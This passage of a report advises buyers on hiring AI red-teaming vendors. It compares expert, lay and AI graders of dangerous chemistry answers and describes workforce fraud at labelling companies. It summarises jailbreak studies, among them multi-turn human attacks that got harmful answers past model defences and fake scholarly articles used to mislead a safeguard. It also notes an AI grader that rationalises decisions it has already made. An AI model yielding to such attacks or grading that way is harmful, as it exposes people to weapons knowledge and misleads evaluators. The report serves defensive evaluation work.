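| Counting technical keywords | 75% |
| Picking the longer answer | 72% |

The last row shows that a grader who knows no chemistry and simply prefers longer answers would agree with the chemists nearly three-quarters of the time, so buyers learn very little from a vendor's claim of 75% agreement with experts. Choosing between two answers is also easier than grading one, and the better of two recipes may still not work.

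Kaunismaa and colleagues tested this more directly by having another AI model plant realistic mistakes in good answers, such as a wrong temperature or steps in the wrong order. The AI grader lowered the score for 50.9% of these mistakes, compared with 10.5% for keyword counting. It missed more than a quarter of even the most obvious ones. Anthropic had used the same kind of keyword count in its early bounty test, where participants exploited the grading.

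The chemists were fairly impressed by the AI grader's reasoning. Of its 120 explanations, they rated 72% "pretty good" or "amazing" and only five below "okay", one of which was blank by mistake. They found two recurring faults. The grader sometimes got numbers wrong when it corrected a chemical property, and it sometimes made overly charitable assumptions in favour of an answer it had already decided was better. The second fault is more worrying, because an explanation that justifies a decision already made can be very convincing to a reader who doesn't know the subject.

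The trial cost $20,545.50, or about $171 per pair, but it's not entirely clear what expertise the graders had. The paper calls them "human chemical weapons experts" in one place and "expert organic chemistry raters" in another. An organic chemist can judge whether a reaction would work, but not necessarily whether the product would be usable as a weapon. A buyer who reads either phrase in a proposal should ask for the experts' backgrounds.

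### What is known about lay graders

In one of the earliest large red-teaming exercises, Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who made 38,961 attacks and rated their own success (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). Some workers asked how to make bombs or drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues admit they didn't know whether those workers had the expertise to evaluate the replies. The researchers also asked them how "actionable" the responses were, but saw no clear signal in the ratings and left them out of the results.

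Three other workers later reviewed 1,000 of the conversations. Their agreement with the original attackers, measured by kappa, was 0.32 when ratings were on a five-point scale. The highest kappa was 0.55, which the researchers got by reducing the ratings to yes or no and leaving out the attackers' ratings.

The gap between that 0.55 and the chemical and biological experts' 0.71 can't be credited to expertise, because the tasks were too different. The workers had to say whether an attacker had got the model to "say something bad", which is vague enough to divide experts too, and much of the material was offensive language, on which nobody is an expert. The exercise shows only that Anthropic couldn't tell whether its graders were competent.

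More recent evidence suggests that wording can sway lay graders. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reanalysed data from 100 people who had rated how harmful requests to an AI were, on a scale from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, but 0 to a request for essentially the same thing in different technical language.

That 100-point swing is the most extreme case and comes from one person's ratings of one pair of requests. Across three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, most ratings were reasonably consistent, with 70.8% within 15 points of each other, but 16.7% were more than 30 points apart.

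The less consistent half of the raters also scored requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a buyer can't screen for it with a questionnaire. A nuclear engineer would presumably have noticed that the two reactor requests meant the same thing, but the analysis didn't compare engineers with anyone else. It also covered only ratings of requests, and judging whether an answer would work is harder.

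Studies in which experts and lay people grade the same chemical or biological answers are hard to find and may not exist. *CAREBench* (2026) used both parents and clinicians to assess answers about child safety, but a parent's opinion is relevant there in a way it wouldn't be for a chemical procedure. The case for expert graders in high-severity domains therefore rests on common sense and on indirect evidence, such as the large share of mistakes that keyword counting misses. The common-sense argument is strong, but nobody seems to have measured how much worse lay graders are, or whether a few weeks' training would make them as good as experts.

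A buyer can run a small version of the missing comparison without any dangerous material. Kaunismaa and colleagues drew on a journal with roughly 2,000 expert-checked procedures for making harmless chemicals. A chemist could take 20 of these, plant a serious mistake in about half, and ask the vendor's graders which ones would fail. A grader who guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. The buyer would have to supervise the test, because graders could look up the original procedures online.

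### Whether AI judges can replace the experts

Microsoft's red team writes in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, January 2025) that AI judges work well for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech. It considers them less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields, where it says "only" subject experts can grade accurately. On several jobs, the team had called in experts to assess content that neither its own staff nor an AI could. The team has a lot of practice, but it gives no error rates, and AI models have improved enormously since the paper came out.

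The usual reply is that a detailed enough scoring guide can replace the expert, especially if an AI applies it. The best evidence for this comes from *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), in which three PhD candidates graded answers to 173 high-risk scientific questions. They agreed only moderately when they gave one overall score for harm (0.568, where 1 is perfect). They agreed much better when they separately scored how workable an answer was (0.811) and how much it added to public knowledge (0.768), so a good scoring guide helps experts too.

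A detailed guide helped the AI judge by a similar amount. When Li and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro how workable the answers were, its agreement with the experts was 0.548. Agreement rose to 0.764 when the AI first looked up material, used it to write a ten-item checklist for each question, and graded the answer against it. On the final combined score, the system reached 0.774. The experts agreed with one another at 0.848 by the same measure, so the AI was not far from as good as another expert.

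The choice of model made a big difference. GPT-4o-mini, with the same checklist method, reached only 0.541 on workability. The same model did badly as the judge in *FUSE*, so its errors there are weak evidence against the AI judges a vendor could use today.

Microsoft's "only" is therefore now too strong. But the 0.774 covers 12 subjects, including law and economics, and may be lower for chemistry or biology alone. The scoring guide also has to be good. The keyword lists in the chemistry trial were a scoring guide of sorts. When Kaunismaa and colleagues used the same method on the journal's harmless procedures, the published versions contained about 40% of the keywords, while an AI model's answers contained 82%. The lists came from AI-written answers, so they favored similar answers, and a lay grader using such a list would make the same mistake. A strong model may also refuse to discuss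 the material at all, and Kaunismaa and colleagues used a jailbroken one.

A company can find out whether an AI judge is accurate only by comparing its grades with those of people who know the answers. Gupta and colleagues suggest letting AI grade first and having experts check its scores, after testing this combination against grading by experts alone. This would save a lot of time, since the PhD candidates in *SciHazard* needed an average of 1.47 hours per answer. A vendor that promises expert grading of 100 answers in a day is offering a much shallower review.

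The experts must also check answers that the AI judge passed as harmless. Suppose the judge reads 1,000 answers and flags 100. If the experts read only those 100, they will remove the false alarms but won't see any dangerous answers the judge missed. If they also read 90 of the other 900, chosen at random, and find three dangerous ones, there are probably about 30 among the 900. At 1.47 hours each, those 190 answers would take one expert about 280 hours, compared with nearly 1,500 for the whole set.

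## Scale AI's contractors and the vetting of labelling workforces

Those 280 hours of grading are worth paying for only if experts do the work. The vendor may be a labelling company, which hires large numbers of contractors to write, rate or correct AI answers that developers then use as training data. These companies increasingly recruit specialists, and several now also sell AI red teaming.

Scale AI is one of several companies that sell AI red teaming. Its rival Surge AI has annotators who try to break clients' AI agents, according to Contrary Research. Surge also supplied the chemists who compared chemical weapons answers for Kaunismaa and colleagues. OpenTrain AI's *Hire AI Red Teamers and Safety SMEs at Scale* offers "100,000+ pre-vetted specialists", and CleverX's *Red Teaming* offers "domain experts". Firstsource, an outsourcing company that serves banks and mortgage lenders, offers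 adversarial testing in *Adversaries and we don't grade on a curve*.

A buyer can learn very little about a workforce's expertise from its size. Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, reports that Scale claims more than 700,000 "M.A.'s, Ph.D.'s, and college graduates". That description covers both virologists and people with film degrees. A buyer who needs three people who have grown viruses should ask how many of the 700,000 have done so and who checked their experience.

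### How labelling companies hire

Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies professionals to OpenAI and Anthropic, has one of the best documented vetting processes. According to Fortune (2026), applicants fill in a form and talk to an AI interviewer about their field, and Mercor's staff then review the result. One recruit told Dzieza that she also had to undergo a background check and install monitoring software.

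An AI interviewer can question a self-described chemist about chemistry, but applicants interview from home and might get good answers from a chatbot. Mercor says it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, more than 80 a day. It had a little over 200 employees in early 2026, according to Forbes' *Mercor's 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026). With so few staff, it probably reviews most applicants only briefly. A buyer should ask whether anyone contacted the applicant's university, because a background check may cover only identity and criminal records.

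Pay varies widely. According to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of a Bloomberg report, Mercor has advertised contract work at $20 to $185 an hour, while Surge has offered up to $1,000 for start-up chief executives and venture capital partners. Mercor also paid about 5,000 people $21 an hour to tag Instagram videos, then ended the project and offered them the same work at $16. "Mercor contractor" on a CV could mean any of these Mercor jobs. Dzieza also spoke to a chemist whose work had included demonstrating poker and singing for AI.

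Contractors can't easily tell a buyer what work they did. One Mercor agreement let them say only that they had provided expertise in a certain field "to improve models for a top AI lab". The vendor knows which tasks a contractor did and how reviewers scored the work, so the buyer has to ask the vendor.

### "Bulba Experts"

Scale's "Bulba Experts" programme shows what can go wrong when nobody checks. Scale was supposed to staff it with experts in various fields to help train Google's AI. In June 2025, Inc. magazine reported from internal documents that contributors had flooded the programme with spam for 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents described "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes", according to Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into ...* in Futurism.

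| Check | What went wrong, according to Inc.'s report |
|---|---|
| Identity | Some banned contributors returned by using a VPN, which hides a user's location |
| Qualification | Clients required certain degrees, but nobody verified them |
| Assignment | The team that assigned contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" on a single team |
| Review | Too few people were available to catch bad work, and many spammers got paid |

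All four checks failed to some extent, but the qualification check seems to have been missing altogether. A former manager who reviewed contributors' work told Inc. that there were "no background checks whatsoever". That left the reviewers to catch the bad work, and there was more of it than they could handle.

Scale's remedies were crude. In memos, it told staff to reject or remove contributors from certain countries, including Kenya and Pakistan. That would exclude a good Kenyan chemist but not an American who had invented a degree. It also advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect AI-written text, which would not catch wrong answers written by people even if it worked perfectly.

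A Scale spokesperson said Inc.'s story was "filled with so many inaccuracies" and that the company had "clear safeguards" to remove spam before anything reached customers. The story relies partly on former contractors and doesn't establish how much spam reached Google. Scale may well have caught most of the gibberish, but a fluent, plausible mistake by someone without the required degree is much harder to catch, because the reviewer has to know the subject.

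This was training-data work, and only part of the lesson applies to red teaming. Successful jailbreaks are fairly hard to fake, because gibberish is unlikely to jailbreak a model and a buyer can rerun any jailbreak that a tester reports. But a tester can easily fake failures by pasting in 200 weak requests and reporting that the model refused them all, which the client may take as good news.

Unverified degrees are probably more dangerous in red teaming than in training data. A training dataset may contain thousands of examples from hundreds of people, so a few bad contributors may do limited harm. But a red team may have only six members, and a member with a false degree may be the only person grading the biology answers.

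### Rented accounts and AI-written work

Even a vendor that checks everyone at sign-up may not know who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts on Outlier, a Scale platform. Contributors register with a name, address, phone number, ID and tax details, but someone in a low-wage country can do the work through an account that belongs to a European or North American, and the two split the pay.

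AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as a man in Spain and met a dealer with a Kenyan phone number, who began opening an Outlier account in the man's name. The dealer used a Spanish internet connection to hide his location. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo ID. They then advertised for people to work on an account. One man who replied said he did maths, chemistry and biology tasks through a Canadian's account and kept half the money.

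Some of the sellers' claims may be false, since the reporters paid one seller $100 and never got an account. Outlier also catches some fraud. A man who said he managed a team of workers complained that it had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity and monitors behaviour for signs of fraud. But an identity check at sign-up can't detect a rented account, because the ID is real and belongs to someone who agreed to the deal. The man using the Canadian account may be a good chemist, but a client couldn't tell.

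Sellers were still offering access to Outlier and Mercor accounts in April 2026, according to TrustMeBro's *AI Training Accounts* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider report. The same month, Forbes reported that Mercor's employees suspected that North Korean operatives were working for the company with stolen credentials.

Forbes also reported, citing former employees, that the manager in charge of Mercor's work for Anthropic signed up two relatives, his father and his brother, as "experts" and paid them bonuses worth several hundred thousand dollars. Mercor said it recovered the money and that no customer lost any. A buyer should still ask that the person who approves experts' qualifications doesn't also run the buyer's account.

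AI-written work is harder to stop, because honest experts also have reasons to submit it. Labelling companies forbid contractors to use AI, but one of Dzieza's interviewees used it anyway. Her job was to write requests that a model would get wrong, which is close to red teaming. When her target time per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, she switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT for help. She then had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

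She was a real retail expert, so checking her qualifications would not have prevented this, but giving her more time might have. A buyer should ask how long testers get for each task and whether they lose pay or work if they take longer.

### Raters who could no longer skip

Contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini models had a different problem, because they were instructed to do tasks outside their expertise. They worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. According to Android Authority, they were originally told to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)".

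In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that raters of Gemini's answers were no longer allowed to skip prompts that needed specialist knowledge. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note saying they didn't know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or it contained harmful content.

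Google replied that the ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but are a "helpful data point" when taken together. A spokesperson added that the new wording wouldn't necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because raters judge only what they understand and can still comment on things like formatting.

That is a fair defence for everyday answers, since someone who knows no physics can still say whether a physics answer is badly laid out. But it would be a poor rule for grading dangerous answers, where the part a generalist doesn't understand may be the part that matters. The note about lacking expertise would help only if it stayed with the rating. A buyer who receives only an average score can't remove the ratings by people who said they didn't know the subject.

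The time labellers spend on each task also matters. One of GlobalLogic's "generalist raters" had ten minutes per task, according to a Guardian report that Casilli (2025) reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. The PhD candidates who graded scientific answers for *SciHazard* spent nearly an hour and a half on each answer.

### What Scale's own red team achieved

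A labelling company can also build a very good team of attackers. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defences for a small open model, Llama 3 8B, against Scale's red teamers. The red teamers had to get harmful answers to 240 requests on subjects such as cybercrime, harassment and chemical weapons. Up to three people could try each request, and each had up to 30 minutes. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks on three of the defences.

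| Defence | Human testers | Best automated attack | All six automated attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | Not run | Not run |

CYGNET's inventors had reported a 0% success rate for comparable attacks, though perhaps under somewhat different conditions. DERTA had never resisted automated attacks very well, so the human testers' 87.9% success rate against it is less impressive than it looks.

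The comparison favoured people by letting them hold a conversation while the automated attacks got a single message. About 92% of the human successes took more than one message. Li and colleagues say that human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more and that their results don't show it is superior. The study is also over two years old, and automated attackers can now hold conversations.

Still, the testers were skilled and had different backgrounds from the "Bulba Experts" contributors. Nearly all had tested at least three frontier language models before release. All were native English speakers from the United States or Canada and had degrees, but only a minority had studied chemistry, biology or cybersecurity at university. Scale gave them all the same training and assigned at least six to each defence. A buyer therefore learns little from Scale's name alone and needs to ask which of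 its workforces will do the job.

The testers, who had no technical experience in biosecurity, found biology much harder. In a separate test of 43 questions, they tried to recover dangerous knowledge that a model's developers had tried to make it forget. They struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the limit, and the team spent 240 hours in total, or about five and a half hours per question. Their success rate was still lower than against any of the four other defences, although they succeeded on 11 more questions than the six automated attacks combined.

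Li and colleagues suggest that such attacks may require experience in the subject. They may be right, but the knowledge might have been hard for anyone to recover, and no biologists attempted the same task. The result supports using generalists who are skilled at attacks, even in biology, if the buyer accepts that they may be slow.

It gives much less support to using them as graders. In the main test, the tester first rated the attack, another person reviewed it, and GPT-4o, an AI model, made the final check. All three judged whether the reply was harmful and answered the request, and no step required a chemist to check the chemistry. For the biology questions, the researchers marked the answers by hand, but their account doesn't give the markers' qualifications.

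The testers' own comments show why expertise matters. One wrote that DERTA had provided "lewisite instructions with almost no resistance". Lewisite is a chemical weapon, and a small model from 2024 could easily have got the procedure wrong. Another thought that some models, especially the one in the biology test, tended to get "confused" or lie, but that it was "not clear which". A virologist might have been able to explain the problem.

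### What to put in the contract

The people behind a good result may have left by the time a buyer hires the company. Meta bought nearly half of Scale in June 2025 and hired its founder, as Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*. Some months later, Scale ended the assignments of a dozen Red Team contractors, according to TelecomLive's *'Your assignment is terminated'*. It is unclear whether any of them had worked on the 2024 study. A buyer impressed by that study should ask which of its testers are still available and name them in the contract.

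Some testers will have good reasons to withhold their names. A virologist, for example, may not want to appear on a list of people who know how to make a pathogen more dangerous. These testers can work under verified pseudonyms. The vendor, or preferably an outside firm, checks the tester's identity and assigns a code, such as T-07, that appears on all of that person's work. To guard against rented accounts, the contract can allow unannounced video calls in which the tester must match the face seen at the identity check and explain a recent attack.

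Proof of a qualification should come directly from the university or certificate issuer, since a contractor can edit a PDF. If the tester uses a pseudonym, the outside firm can collect the proof and confirm it to the buyer. For a big team on low-risk work, checking a sample may be enough. If 4 of 20 testers have false degrees, checking 5 at random has a 72% chance of exposing at least one, and checking 10 has a 96% chance. For a high-severity domain, the buyer should check everyone, because a single false degree could undermine the result.

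The buyer also needs a record of every attempt, showing the tester's code, the time, the model version, the full conversation and who graded the reply. The record should include failed attempts, since they are the only evidence of serious work when testers find no flaws. It is safest for the buyer to keep the record itself and give each tester a separate login. The vendor's monitoring software is a poor substitute. Besides the retail expert, Dzieza met a man who turned it off so he could work unpaid and meet his targets.

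The record should also say when a tester used AI. A total ban makes sense for a company selling human-written training data, but it could make red teaming worse. One of Scale's testers used ChatGPT to write fake scholarly articles, which helped get CYGNET to treat harmful material as harmless. That was a legitimate attack, and a client would want to know how it worked. For grading, however, a buyer who pays for a chemist's judgement can reasonably forbid the chemist to get it from a chatbot.

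Finally, the contract should bar the vendor from replacing a tester without notice. Five working days' notice would give the buyer time to see the same proof for the replacement and refuse anyone unsuitable. If a tester falls ill, the vendor could send a substitute at once, as long as the record identifies the substitute's work so that the buyer can have it repeated.

Labelling companies may find this last term the hardest to accept. They keep more contractors than they need and call on whoever is free. A senior employee at one of them told Dzieza that vendors "don't really make promises to people". A contractor with no guaranteed work may have taken another job by the time the test starts, so a buyer who wants a particular virologist in March should expect to pay for her time that month even if the model isn't ready.
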